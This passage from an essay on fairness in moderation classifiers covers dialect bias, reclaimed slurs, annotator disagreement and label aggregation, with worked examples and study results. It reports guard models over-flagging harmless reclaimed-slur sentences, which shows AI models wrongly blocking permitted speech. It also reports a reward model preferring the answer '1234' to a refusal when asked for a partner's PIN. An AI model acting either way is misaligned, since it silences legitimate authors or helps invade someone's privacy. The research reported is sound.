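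If the tool assigns authors to the wrong group at random, the measured gap shrinks. Suppose the true false-alarm rates are 20% for islanders and 10% for mainlanders. The tool sorts acceptable posts into two piles. Islanders wrote 70% of the "islander" pile, and mainlanders wrote 90% of the "mainlander" pile. The first pile has a false-alarm rate of 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17%, and the second has 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%. The audit reports a gap of 6 points when the real one is 10. In general,

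measured gap = true gap × (p + q − 1)

where p and q are the correct shares of the two piles. Here the factor is 0.7 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.6. An auditor who learned p and q from a small survey could divide by it and recover the 10 points. If p + q = 1, both piles contain the same mix of authors and the measured gap is zero, however unfair the classifier.

Dialect inference breaks the assumption that mistakes are random, because the inference tool and the classifier react to the same words. Suppose islanders write 400 of their 1,000 acceptable posts in island dialect, and the classifier flags 25% of those but 10% of everything else, including all mainlanders' posts. It flags 160 of the islanders' posts, or 16%, which is 6 points above the mainlanders' rate. An auditor who sorted the posts by dialect would report a gap of 15 points. That is the correct gap between posts in island dialect and other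 posts, but it overstates the gap between islanders and mainlanders because most islanders' posts are not in the dialect.

A similar pattern appears in the data from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). One classifier gave tweets in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, against 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English. For tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0% for African Americans and 13.5% for white people. The gap was about 20 points by dialect and 6.5 by race. The two collections differ in other ways too, but a platform that uses a dialect gap to measure racial bias may get a very inaccurate figure.

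### The first studies of dialect

Sap and colleagues studied two widely used collections of labelled tweets. The first contained about 25,000 tweets found by searching Twitter for terms from a hate-speech lexicon. Annotators had labelled each one as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The second contained about 100,000 tweets. In both, annotators had given the harsher labels more often to tweets that appeared to be in African American English (AAE). Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on held-out tweets.

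| Training collection | Measure | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Non-offensive tweets called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 25,000 tweets | Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| 100,000 tweets | Non-abusive tweets called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 tweets | Accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets, even though it made false alarms on them five times as often. Annotators had labeled the great majority of the AAE tweets in that collection offensive, so a classifier that did the same usually matched their labels. Someone checking accuracy parity would have concluded that the classifier was unfair to white authors.

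The 46.3% figure is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, "non-offensive" includes tweets that annotators had labeled as hate speech, so some of these errors confuse two kinds of abuse and do not wrong the people who wrote the tweets. Second, if annotators misread harmless AAE tweets as offensive, the classifier's flags on those tweets count as correct, and the true rate of false alarms is higher than the table shows.

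Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets to test whether annotators misread the dialect. They asked paid workers whether each tweet was offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet. A second also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat this as a hint of the author's race. A third was told to consider the author's likely race. Five people judged each tweet in each condition. Workers who saw only the tweet judged that AAE tweets could offend someone 42.5% of the time. That fell to 33.1% in the dialect group and 30.1% in the race group. Only the race instruction significantly lowered the share of tweets that offended the workers themselves.

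The experiment shows that part of the "offensiveness" in these collections came from annotators not knowing who was speaking, but it does not show which set of judgements was right. Three quarters of the workers who gave their race were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, asked whether the problem was limited to a few datasets. They trained the same simple type of classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, then applied the classifiers to tweets by users whose language matched that of Black or white neighbourhoods, according to Blodgett's model. All five classifiers assigned at least one abusive label significantly more often to the Black-aligned tweets. The classifier trained on the largest dataset labelled 17.8% of the Black-aligned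 tweets abusive and 11.1% hateful, compared with 8.0% and 6.1% of the white-aligned tweets.

These are shares of all tweets, since nobody had labelled the tweets for abuse. Davidson and colleagues tried to narrow the comparison to tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with a form of the n-word ending in "-a", most gaps shrank, and one classifier called the white-aligned tweets hateful more often (64.5% against 57.8%). Among tweets with a common insult to women, the classifier trained on the largest collection still called Black-aligned tweets hateful 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones. Davidson and colleagues also note that the words that mark a tweet as abusive may be among those Blodgett's model uses to recognise the dialect, in which case some of the gap would appear whatever the people tweeting meant.

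The study's most useful finding for someone building a classifier may be that having activists label the data did not prevent racial disparities. Feminist and anti-racism activists had labelled one of the five collections, on the theory that they would recognise abuse. The classifier trained on it still called Black-aligned tweets sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones, although both rates were low, at 2.3% and 1.2%. This was partly because of how researchers had gathered the tweets. Searching by keyword picks up many tweets from communities that use those words casually, so annotators label a sample in which the dialect and the rude words nearly always appear together.

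### In-group speech and reclaimed slurs

Some groups use language among themselves that would be abusive from anyone else. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective and found that many of these accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. They explain this by "mock impoliteness", in which LGBTQ people trade insults with each other to cope with hostility. White nationalists can put their views politely. No platform would want to act on such a ranking, although an account's toxicity score is not a false-alarm rate.

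In 2021, Oliver Haimson and colleagues surveyed users about removals of their own posts. Conservative, transgender and Black participants all reported more removals than others did, but for different kinds of posts. Conservatives' removed posts often broke the platform's rules, for example by containing misinformation, while trans and Black participants often described removed posts about their identity or about racism that followed the rules or fell into a grey area. A count of removals alone would miss this difference. The surveys cannot measure a classifier's error rate, because people may judge their own posts kindly and can seldom tell whether a person or a program made the decision. They do, however, cover removed posts that outside auditors cannot see.

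Reclaimed slurs are the hardest case. Davidson and colleagues explain that the n-word is generally a racist insult when it ends in "-er", while African Americans typically use the "-a" form innocently among themselves. Critics had objected to an earlier dataset because its annotators could label the "-a" form offensive. Davidson and colleagues accept that a platform should not penalise African Americans for using it, but point out that this doesn't settle what to do when a white user says it to a Black user.

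Classifiers handled reclaimed slurs badly from the start. According to Sabadin and colleagues, the four systems that the HateCheck team tested in 2021 correctly passed only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but nearly all harmless sentences with ordinary swearing. Sentences like "That's a great fucking idea" are common enough in training data for a model to learn that they are harmless, whereas friendly uses of slurs are rare there.

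### What newer tests find

Dialect bias persists in models that platforms can still download. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, scored 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 in standard American English with toxic-bert, a free and widely used toxicity model. The AAE tweets averaged 0.279 for toxicity and the others 0.148. On a separate scale for identity hate, the averages were 0.046 and 0.005. Ghimire treated every tweet as harmless, so an unknown part of the difference may reflect real insults. Toxic-bert's makers have since replaced it, and Ghimire did not test the successor.

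Sabadin and colleagues tested more recent systems. All three researchers are connected to a company that sells detection of harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in finding fault with the usual approach. However, they ran only free models on public test sentences. Three of the systems were guard models, which are language models that developers use to screen what people ask a chatbot. The smallest, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, flagged 52% of English sentences with harmless reclaimed slurs. It flagged 41% of all harmless English sentences that resemble hate, including those that quote abuse to condemn it. A larger version flagged 26% of these sentences, and PolyGuard, which was built for 17 languages, flagged 61%. None of the three was built to moderate social media posts, but their errors on reclaimed slurs are consistent with what Chance and Chang found for a different set of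 systems.

The test also covered ten other languages, whose writers can be treated as author groups too. PolyGuard flagged 69% of harmless sentences in Arabic, more than in any other language. The small Qwen3Guard flagged only 23% of harmless sentences in Hindi written in Latin letters, its lowest figure, but it also missed 72% of the veiled hate in that language because it flagged very little there. An audit of fairness to authors therefore needs the recall for each language or dialect as well as the rate of false flags.

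### Moderation decisions and generated text

Much of the recent work on dialect concerns what chatbots write. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to respond to the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences on sensitive subjects. In some prompts the user stated a race or nationality, as in "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", and others were written in AAE or Singaporean English instead. Stating a Black identity made refusals more likely. Writing in dialect reduced refusals almost to zero and made the answers less sanitised, especially on politics and religion.

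These results suggest that chatbots give AAE speakers more freedom than others, but toxicity classifiers give the dialect higher scores. A refusal depends on how developers trained a chatbot to respond to requests, whereas a toxicity score depends on which posts annotators called abusive. A platform that moderates with a general language model therefore has to test the moderation itself rather than rely on refusal rates. Haq and Saldías also used a language model to help write their dialect requests, so speakers of either dialect might not find them natural.

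Developers use reward models to score possible answers while training a chatbot, which learns to give the kind that scores well. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, first in mainstream English and then translated into African American Language (their name for AAE). The models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often after translation, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. For the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English but scored the answer "1234" higher in African American Language.

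All 17 also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English than to the same answers translated into the dialect. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a program did the translating, and in an earlier test speakers of the dialect rated the naturalness of such texts at about 3 out of 5. With pairs of texts from human writers and translators, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored the dialect higher and two showed no clear difference. This second comparison is also flawed, because Mire and colleagues scored the pairs without any question attached, which is an unusual input for a reward model.

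Moderation classifiers can also influence what chatbots write. Haq and Saldías cite research showing that the automatic filters developers apply to training text, including toxicity filters, remove a disproportionate amount of African American Language. It makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in the large collections. When these filters wrongly flag a post, its author never finds out and has no one to appeal to.

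### Changing the labels, the model or the threshold

One remedy is relabelling the training posts, using annotators who speak the dialect or are given information about it. This addresses the cause that Sap and colleagues identified. In 2021, Xuhui Zhou, Sap and others found that correcting the labels worked better than automatic ways of removing bias from a trained model. Relabelling is slow, though, and annotators' own beliefs still shape the new labels. It also doesn't change which posts were selected. If keyword searches brought in AAE mainly through its rudest tweets, the classifier will be trained on few ordinary ones, however carefully people label them.

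Adversarial training tries to hide the author's dialect from the model, much as GetFair hides the subject. Mengzhou Xia, Anjalie Field and Yulia Tsvetkov tried this in 2020 and reduced false alarms on AAE tweets with little loss in detecting hate speech. The method needs training posts labeled by dialect, and these labels usually come from Blodgett's model, so that model's mistakes carry over. If annotators called dialect tweets offensive more often, a model that cannot detect dialect will match their labels less often, and its measured accuracy may fall even where it has become fairer. Mire and colleagues describe methods that correct models after the fact as often brittle.

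Moving the threshold is the easiest change. Suppose the platform raises it for everybody, and the false-alarm rate falls from 16% to 8% for islanders and from 10% to 4% for mainlanders. The gap shrinks from six points to four, but islanders go from 1.6 times as likely as mainlanders to be wrongly flagged to twice as likely. Ghimire found that toxic-bert flagged more AAE than standard English at every threshold short of the extremes, so no single setting made it fair.

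A separate, higher threshold for posts in dialect could equalise the two rates. But the platform would have to keep guessing every author's dialect, which many users would dislike, and anyone could get the more lenient treatment by imitating the dialect, including people mocking its speakers. More abuse in the dialect would also get through, so its speakers would lose protection, as Sabadin and colleagues point out.

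### Why authors and subjects need different models

Fairness to authors usually means that signs of an author's group should not change the score their post receives. "She at the library studying", one of Ghimire's examples, means the same as "She is at the library studying", so a fair classifier would score the two alike. An auditor can test this by rewriting acceptable posts from one dialect into another, as long as a speaker of the dialect has checked the rewrites.

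The meaning of a post often depends on which group it is about, as in "They still want the good seats", so a classifier has to learn which remarks demean which groups. Gupta and colleagues therefore give each group of subjects its own branch in their model, while most remedies for unfairness to authors try to make groups of authors indistinguishable.

Dialect and subject can be hard to separate because the same words can indicate both. When a Black author writes about Black people in AAE, the vocabulary helps the model identify the subject but also raises the risk of a false alarm. A model that can no longer recognise the dialect also loses a clue that a reclaimed slur is friendly. In-group speech is therefore an exception to the rule that the author's group should not count.

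A platform could consider the author's identity if it had a reliable way to learn it. A statement in a profile is easy to fake, and demanding proof would be worse than most of the false alarms. The conversation is probably a better guide, since it shows whether the people addressed reply with jokes or block the author, but reading it exposes more private talk to automatic analysis. Even then, people may disagree about what the author's identity excuses. The two islanders who marked Ines's joke as abusive did not know that an islander had written it, and knowing might not have changed their minds.

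## Deciding whose judgement sets the label

Recall, false-alarm rates and accuracy all assume the labels are correct, so they cannot show whether the labels leave out an annotator's judgement. Even a classifier that reproduces its labels perfectly can be unfair to annotators whose views the project discarded when it merged several judgements into one label.

### How a vote erases a consistent minority

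Suppose the five people who read Ines's joke then label ten posts about islanders. Mara and Teo are islanders, and Paul, Ruth and Jan are mainlanders.

| Posts | Mara and Teo | Paul, Ruth and Jan | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 open insults | Abusive | Abusive | Abusive |
| 3 veiled remarks | Abusive | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 3 harmless mentions | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

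A classifier that learns the majority labels perfectly has 100% recall and no false alarms when scored against those labels. It misses three of the seven posts that Mara and Teo labelled abusive, so its recall against their labels is 57%. It agrees with each mainlander on all ten posts and with each islander on seven. An auditor can find that 30-point gap in agreement only if the project kept the individual labels.

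Majority voting is popular because it filters out careless mistakes. If each of five annotators makes a careless mistake on one post in ten, independently of the others, at least three of them are wrong on fewer than 1% of posts. But the vote treats Mara and Teo's shared view just as it treats two careless mistakes. By the same arithmetic, if one person in ten in the annotator pool is an islander, a random panel of five has an islander majority less than 1% of the time. Collecting 25 labels per post from that pool would make an islander majority practically impossible.

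Any single decision on the three veiled remarks overrides somebody, so a perfect score with both groups is impossible. An auditor can still reasonably ask whether anyone chose the outcome. Here, mainlanders' judgement settled what demeans islanders because of who had signed up for the work, and nobody had decided that it should.

### Where in-group and out-group annotators differ

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, tested whether members of a group judge toxicity towards it differently from outsiders. They took 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups from the ToxiGen collection and had a language model place them in hostile or harmless Reddit-style conversations, which gave 6,822 posts in all. Six US residents, three from the group concerned and three from outside it, rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to that group. A score above 3 counted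 as toxic.

The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Suvarna and colleagues call a disagreement "missed harm" when the in-group annotators find a post toxic and the out-group annotators do not, and "amplified harm" when the reverse happens. The table shows which kind was more common for each group, and how often two systems matched the in-group labels. The systems are OpenAI's moderation service and a version of Meta's open model, Llama, that the team trained on in-group labels.

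| Group | More common disagreement | Agreement among annotators (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | OpenAI's service | Llama trained on in-group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | Missed harm | 0.32 | 70.0% | 77.8% |
| Black | Amplified harm | 0.32 | 53.5% | 71.8% |
| Jewish | Amplified harm | 0.41 | 59.5% | 67.9% |
| Latino | Balanced | 0.34 | 63.2% | 67.6% |
| LGBTQ+ | Amplified harm | 0.30 | 68.2% | 71.2% |
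| Mexican | Balanced | 0.40 | 56.3% | 79.3% |
| Muslim | Balanced | 0.34 | 64.6% | 75.0% |
| Women | Amplified harm | 0.47 | 73.8% | 85.0% |

Out-group annotators rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than in-group annotators did. They rated only posts about Asian people as less toxic, so only those ratings fit the common worry that outsiders overlook harm. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become especially alert to offence against some of these groups. That alertness also does harm, presumably in part to authors from the same groups, whose jokes and complaints about their own lives are removed.

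I would not lean on the 27.5% itself.

When panels from different groups disagree, a cautious auditor might allow for the fact that two panels from the same group would also disagree quite often. If 70% of a group find a post toxic, a majority of a three-person panel from that group will find it toxic 78% of the time, and two such panels will reach different verdicts about a third of the time. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, found that the majority of men and the majority of women agreed on 74% of labels for possibly sexist tweets. They took this as a sign of consistency, although the 26% disagreement is about as large as that in *ModelCitizens*. The direction of the differences is better evidence of real disagreement between groups than their number, since chance would not shift labels one way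 for posts about Asian people and the other way for posts about Black people.

The choice of labels also made only a small difference to the trained model's accuracy. Suvarna and colleagues trained Llama three times and scored each version against in-group labels. It was right 75.2% of the time after training on in-group labels, 74.9% after training on a majority vote of all six annotators, and 72.3% after training on out-group labels. On 669 test posts, the majority-vote version got about two fewer posts right than the in-group version, and the out-group version about 19 fewer. But half the annotators in the majority vote were in-group, and few projects have a share close to that. Perspective was right 58.6% of the time, slightly worse than calling every post harmless, since about 40% of the posts were toxic.

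Annotators' beliefs affect their labels, as does their group membership. Sap and colleagues reported in 2022 that conservative annotators, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black statements toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. Such labelling is unfair both to the subjects of anti-Black statements and to authors who write in African American English. In 2023, Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found that annotators' stereotypes about a group were linked to how they labelled hate against it, and that a classifier's systematic errors also followed stereotypes.

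### How much identity explains

Knowing an annotator's race, age or gender nevertheless does little to predict how that person will label a typical post. Mohammadi and colleagues modelled the sources of variation in labels for 6,920 tweets in English and Spanish. By the variances they report, differences between tweets account for about 79% of the variation, differences between annotators, after allowing for demographics, for 13%, and language for under 1%. In their abstract, they attribute the remaining 8% to demographics, but that remainder is the random noise that a model of this type always includes. They report no separate share for demographics.

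Looking at a single trait can also mislead. In the same analysis, Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of white annotators of calling a tweet sexist, though the evidence was weak, and annotators living in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of those in Europe. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that a Black annotator in Africa had about 0.3 times the odds of a white annotator in Europe. Gender made no significant difference, even though the subject was sexism.

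Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, studied four English datasets of offensive or hateful comments. Their method accounts for how strict each annotator is in general and how harsh each comment is in general. Otherwise, a few strict women in a small pool can look like an effect of gender. In two of the datasets, annotator traits mattered only in combination with each other or with features of the comment. Older annotators reacted more strongly to hateful words than younger ones, and in one dataset the gap between liberals and conservatives widened with age. In a third dataset, Maurer and colleagues split the annotators into two halves with similar backgrounds, and only about half of the effects appeared in both.

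The most consistent predictors, found in the fourth dataset, were whether the annotator was happy to see the particular comment and whether they wanted it removed. Maurer and colleagues see these as a sign that attitudes to specific posts matter more than demographics. However, wanting a comment removed is so close to calling it toxic that it hardly explains the label.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested the value of demographics differently, by checking whether they help a language model predict an individual's labels. They trained the model on 147,297 judgements of offensiveness, politeness and similar qualities. Some versions received only the text, others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and others received the text and a number identifying the annotator. Demographics helped a little and the number helped much more, but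 neither helped with annotators who were not in the training data.

Demographics improved predictions mainly for annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the data, such as the only Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree. Their profiles in effect identified them as individuals. Profiles shared by many annotators added almost nothing. Orlikowski and other colleagues had reached a similar result in 2023 and connected it to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring what a person thinks from the average of their group. But Eve Fleisig and colleagues found in 2023 that demographics predicted individual ratings better than identifying numbers did.

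Some disagreement may not be tied to any group of annotators. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, took comments whose ratings split into opposing camps and looked for a group of three or more annotators whose members did not split. In two datasets with about five annotators per comment, they checked every possible group and found that some comments had no such group. In two datasets with about 70 or more annotators per conversation, there were too many groups to check, so they tried 1,000 random divisions of the annotators and always found such a group.

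That contrast is partly arithmetic, because three people who gave the same rating count as a united group, and any 11 people using a five-point scale must include at least three who gave the same one. Even so, five labels are often too few to tell whose disagreement a project is looking at. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that about 20 per comment are enough. They also found that race and gender help explain the splits, but the formula for their measure contradicts their explanation of its sign, so it is hard to tell from their figures which groups were united and which were divided.

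Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, examined whose labels language models tend to match. Across four datasets, the chance that a model agreed with an annotator stayed between 46% and 55% whatever the annotator's gender, race or education. The models agreed more often with white annotators on offensiveness and with non-white annotators on one toxicity dataset. Disagreement among the annotators predicted this agreement far better than their demographics did. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern.

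That conclusion is too broad, because an average over all posts can hide a large disagreement about a few. Mara and Teo differ from the mainlanders on 30% of posts about islanders and on no others. If one post in 50 is about islanders, a model that always sides with the mainlanders agrees with Mara and Teo 99.4% of the time, and an audit of the whole collection would find nothing wrong. Brown and colleagues also put everyone who was not white into one category and did not match annotators to posts about their own group. The small overall effects are therefore compatible with the clear directions in *ModelCitizens*. Identity seems to matter mostly for particular posts, so an auditor has to examine those posts.

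### Recruiting by group and keeping every label

Hiring islanders to label posts about islanders is the obvious remedy, but finding them is difficult. ToxiGen covers 13 groups, but Suvarna and colleagues kept only eight, partly because the recruitment website had too few members of the other five. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, reports that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, on which most labelling tasks are unusable.

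The annotators a project recruits from a group may not resemble the group as a whole. In *ModelCitizens*, 90% of the Jewish annotators were men and 97% of the Black annotators were Christian. Researchers also tend to drop small groups during analysis. Mohammadi and colleagues removed 69 of their 725 annotators because too few people shared their traits, including the only three from the Middle East. This was statistically sensible, since nobody can estimate a group's tendencies from three people, but it meant that a study of demographic bias could not report anything about such small groups.

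Keeping every label costs nothing extra once a project has collected them, and it lets others recompute the outcome under a different rule. It also helps in training. In experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues, models trained with information about who gave each label came closer to the real spread of opinion on contested texts. But the platform must still remove Ines's joke or leave it up, so someone has to reduce the differing labels to one decision.

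Discussion is another option. Munir and colleagues cite a study of hate speech in conflict zones in which annotators disagreed on up to 71% of posts, and local experts had to deliberate to settle the labels. Discussion is slow, and a confident majority can persuade a minority to give way, but it at least puts the minority's reasons on record.

### Jury learning

In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, which makes the choice of judges explicit. Their model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new post. The platform then specifies the makeup of a jury. For posts about islanders, for example, it might require that six of the 12 jurors be islanders. The program randomly draws annotators who meet the specification, predicts each one's verdict and combines the verdicts. It repeats this with many juries and takes the median result. When Gordon and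 colleagues let practitioners choose their own juries, the juries were diverse and changed 14% of the decisions.

An advantage of the jury method is that somebody must write down who decides. A prioritisation weight, which sets how much one annotator group's view counts on posts about a given subject group, also records that choice, as a number. The jurors never see the post, however; a model predicts their verdicts. Orlikowski and colleagues' results suggest that such predictions are trustworthy only for people whose past labels the model was trained on. Gordon and colleagues do model individuals, which avoids the worst of this problem. But if a jury has six seats for islanders and the dataset contains only three islanders, all six seats go to predictions of the same three people, and the jury's apparent balance rests on very little data.

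### Correcting the vote

Another approach keeps the vote but adjusts its result. In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) use demographic parity, the condition that the same share of posts about each group should receive the positive label. They show that a majority vote can magnify a bias that annotators share. If each annotator flags 55% of posts about islanders and 45% of posts about mainlanders, and their choices are otherwise independent, a majority of five flags 59% and 41%. The gap grows from 10 points to nearly 19, and with 25 annotators it is about 39.

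More reassuringly, Singer and colleagues also prove that if enough annotators are usually right, the gap in the majority's labels approaches the true gap as the crowd grows. This condition is demanding, because if the good annotators are right 70% of the time and the others may be as bad as possible, the good ones must make up more than 71% of the crowd. The theorem also assumes that every post has a true label, which Mara and Paul dispute.

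Their correction, FairCrowd, changes how many votes it takes to label a post abusive. If annotators flag posts about islanders more often, and there are equal numbers of posts about the two groups, it might require 60% of the votes for a post about islanders and only 40% for a post about mainlanders. It chooses the thresholds that bring the shares of posts labelled abusive in the two groups close enough with the least loss of accuracy. Ines's joke got two votes out of five, so it would stay acceptable. A post about mainlanders with the same two votes would be exactly at the 40% threshold, where the method picks the label at random with weighted odds.

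This addresses fairness to subjects, since the groups are the people the posts describe. Mara's vote still counts for no more than Paul's, and the higher bar for posts about islanders makes it even harder for Mara and Teo to get a veiled remark labelled abusive. Demographic parity is also a questionable aim here. In the audit described earlier, 15% of posts about islanders and 5% of posts about mainlanders were abusive, so to equalise the shares labelled abusive, FairCrowd would have to label real abuse as acceptable or harmless posts about mainlanders as abusive.

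### Language models standing in for groups

If islander annotators are scarce, a project can ask a language model how islanders would judge a post. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested when this works, using 120 online comments, each with first-hand judgements from at least 50 members of a group. The researchers asked models, and other people, what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic. One answer from a model came about as close to women's average judgement as the combined answers of three to five women.

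The reason lies in how errors average out. For k answers, the expected squared error is

b² + V × (r + (1 − r)/k)

where b is the systematic error, V the variance of a single answer, and r the correlation between the errors of different answers. When randomly chosen women report their own views, b and r are zero, so the error is V/k and keeps falling as more women answer. A model's answers hardly vary, so V is small and one answer is nearly as good as ten, but b never goes away.

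Matching four women is a low bar. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's yes or no has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 as an estimate of that share. Averaging four answers reduces this to 0.06, a typical error of about 24 percentage points. The result therefore reflects how little a project learns from four labels as much as the skill of the models.

People asked to guess the views of a group they did not belong to did worse than the models, and the gap was largest for women guessing men's views. The models' errors were larger for smaller or more specific groups, for instance for college-educated Black women than for college-educated people as a whole. People beat most of the models at identifying the comments on which men and non-binary people would differ. Switching on a model's step-by-step reasoning often made its estimates worse. The model tended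 to drift from estimating the group's view to applying its own definition of toxicity.

Asking a model to play a member of the group is even less reliable. Mohammadi and colleagues gave models demographic profiles and found little or no gain. Llama's accuracy on Spanish tweets fell from 64% to 58%, although the models they tested date from 2024. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025) reported better results in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*. They had two models judge 1,200 ToxiGen posts, once as a member of the group concerned and once as an outsider. For posts about Muslims, for example, the models played a Muslim and a Catholic. The models were more accurate as group members for all six groups, mainly because they caught more hate, but they were better at recognising harmless posts as outsiders.

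There are two reasons to doubt that these characters resemble real people. First, Gajewska and colleagues measured accuracy against ToxiGen's original labels, which came from annotators who had not been matched to the groups in the posts. Second, in *ModelCitizens*, which also draws on ToxiGen, real Black, Jewish, LGBTQ+ and women annotators more often found less harm than outsiders did, whereas the simulated members erred towards seeing more. The models may have reproduced a common idea of how an offended person behaves.

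Having people check a model's labels does not fully solve this. Munir and colleagues report that workers who see a plausible suggestion from a machine are much more likely to confirm it than to make the effort to disagree. An islander who reviews posts that a model has already marked "acceptable" is therefore in a weaker position than one who labels the posts first. Even an accurate estimate of islanders' views gives them no say in the decision, and Amin and colleagues themselves say that in some settings the people affected should take part directly, however good the estimates are.

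### Annotators as workers

How projects pay people partly determines whether a minority's judgement is kept. Many projects check quality by comparing each annotator with the rest. Mara and Teo agree with the majority on 70% of posts about islanders, so a project that dismisses anyone below 80% would lose both of them and their dissenting labels. Annotators can anticipate this. Munir and colleagues describe some, particularly in poorer countries, who suppress their own view and guess what the client wants because they may otherwise not get paid. High agreement in a dataset may therefore reflect fear of losing income.

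Annotators' pay and protection vary widely. Suvarna and colleagues paid at least 16 US dollars an hour for sessions of under half an hour, warned people about the content in advance and gave them a guide to mental health support. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had taken home between about 1.32 and 2 dollars an hour for labelling passages that described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide. The outsourcing firm Sama employed them under a contract with OpenAI, which wanted a detector for toxic text so that other people would not have to read it.

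Courts have dealt mainly with moderators, whose decisions can later become training labels. In *Scola v. Facebook*, a class action in a California state court, moderators said that constant exposure to violent and abusive material had caused post-traumatic stress and other conditions. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing.

Recruiting by group concentrates this exposure on the people the abuse is about. Suppose a project has 200 annotators, ten of them islanders, and collects five labels for each of 2,000 posts about islanders, 600 of which are abusive. If it assigns posts at random, each annotator reads 50, of which 15 are abusive. If it requires three of the five labels to come from islanders, each islander reads 600 posts, including 180 that abuse their own group, while the other annotators read about 21 each. The rule is meant to respect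 islanders' judgement, but it gives them 12 times as many posts to read and probably makes each one more painful.

Paying higher rates for in-group labelling, limiting daily exposure and letting annotators skip posts is more defensible than asking for the work as a favour, though it costs more money. Munir and colleagues cite evidence that volunteers often label specialised material more accurately than paid workers because they care about the result, which may tempt projects to rely on them. Doing so would leave abused groups to do unpaid work for their own protection.

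A project can also be more selective about which posts it sends to islanders. Everybody agreed about the four open insults, so Mara and Teo's labels changed nothing there, and islanders need not read them. Sending islanders only the posts on which other annotators disagree would miss the veiled remarks, on which Mara and Teo's judgement differs, because Paul, Ruth and Jan all thought those were fine. A random sample of the posts that outsiders passed as harmless would include some veiled remarks and few open insults.

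## Where the three demands conflict

Authors, subjects and annotators all depend on the same moderation decisions, but an auditor has to group the posts differently for each.

| | Authors | Subjects | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose trait defines the group | The person who wrote the post | The people the post is about | The person who labelled the post |
| Error that harms them | A false alarm on their acceptable post | A miss on abuse about them | A final label that overrides their judgement |
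| Data the auditor needs | Each author's group, or a guess from their language, and reliable labels for acceptable posts | The groups each post is about, and reliable labels for abusive posts | Every individual label, and the group of whoever gave it |
| Fair result | Acceptable posts run the same low risk of a flag, whoever wrote them | Abuse has the same high chance of a flag, whoever it is about | Each group has a share of influence that somebody chose and can defend |

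The table omits annotators' exposure to disturbing material because that exposure depends on how a project divides the work, and changing the classifier's errors would not fix it.

### One classifier at two thresholds

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 posts. Members of group G wrote 1,000 of them, of which 50 are abusive and 950 acceptable. Other people wrote the remaining 9,000, of which 400 are abusive and 8,600 acceptable. Of the 450 abusive posts, 150 are about G. The platform is choosing between two classifier thresholds. Authors in G get more false alarms at both, perhaps because the classifier penalises their dialect.

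| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse about G that it flags | 60 of 150 (40%) | 105 of 150 (70%) |
| Other abuse that it flags | 180 of 300 (60%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Acceptable posts by G's members that it flags | 38 of 950 (4%) | 114 of 950 (12%) |
| Acceptable posts by others that it flags | 86 of 8,600 (1%) | 344 of 8,600 (4%) |
| Recall gap between subjects | 20 points | 10 points |
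| False-alarm gap between authors | 3 points | 8 points |

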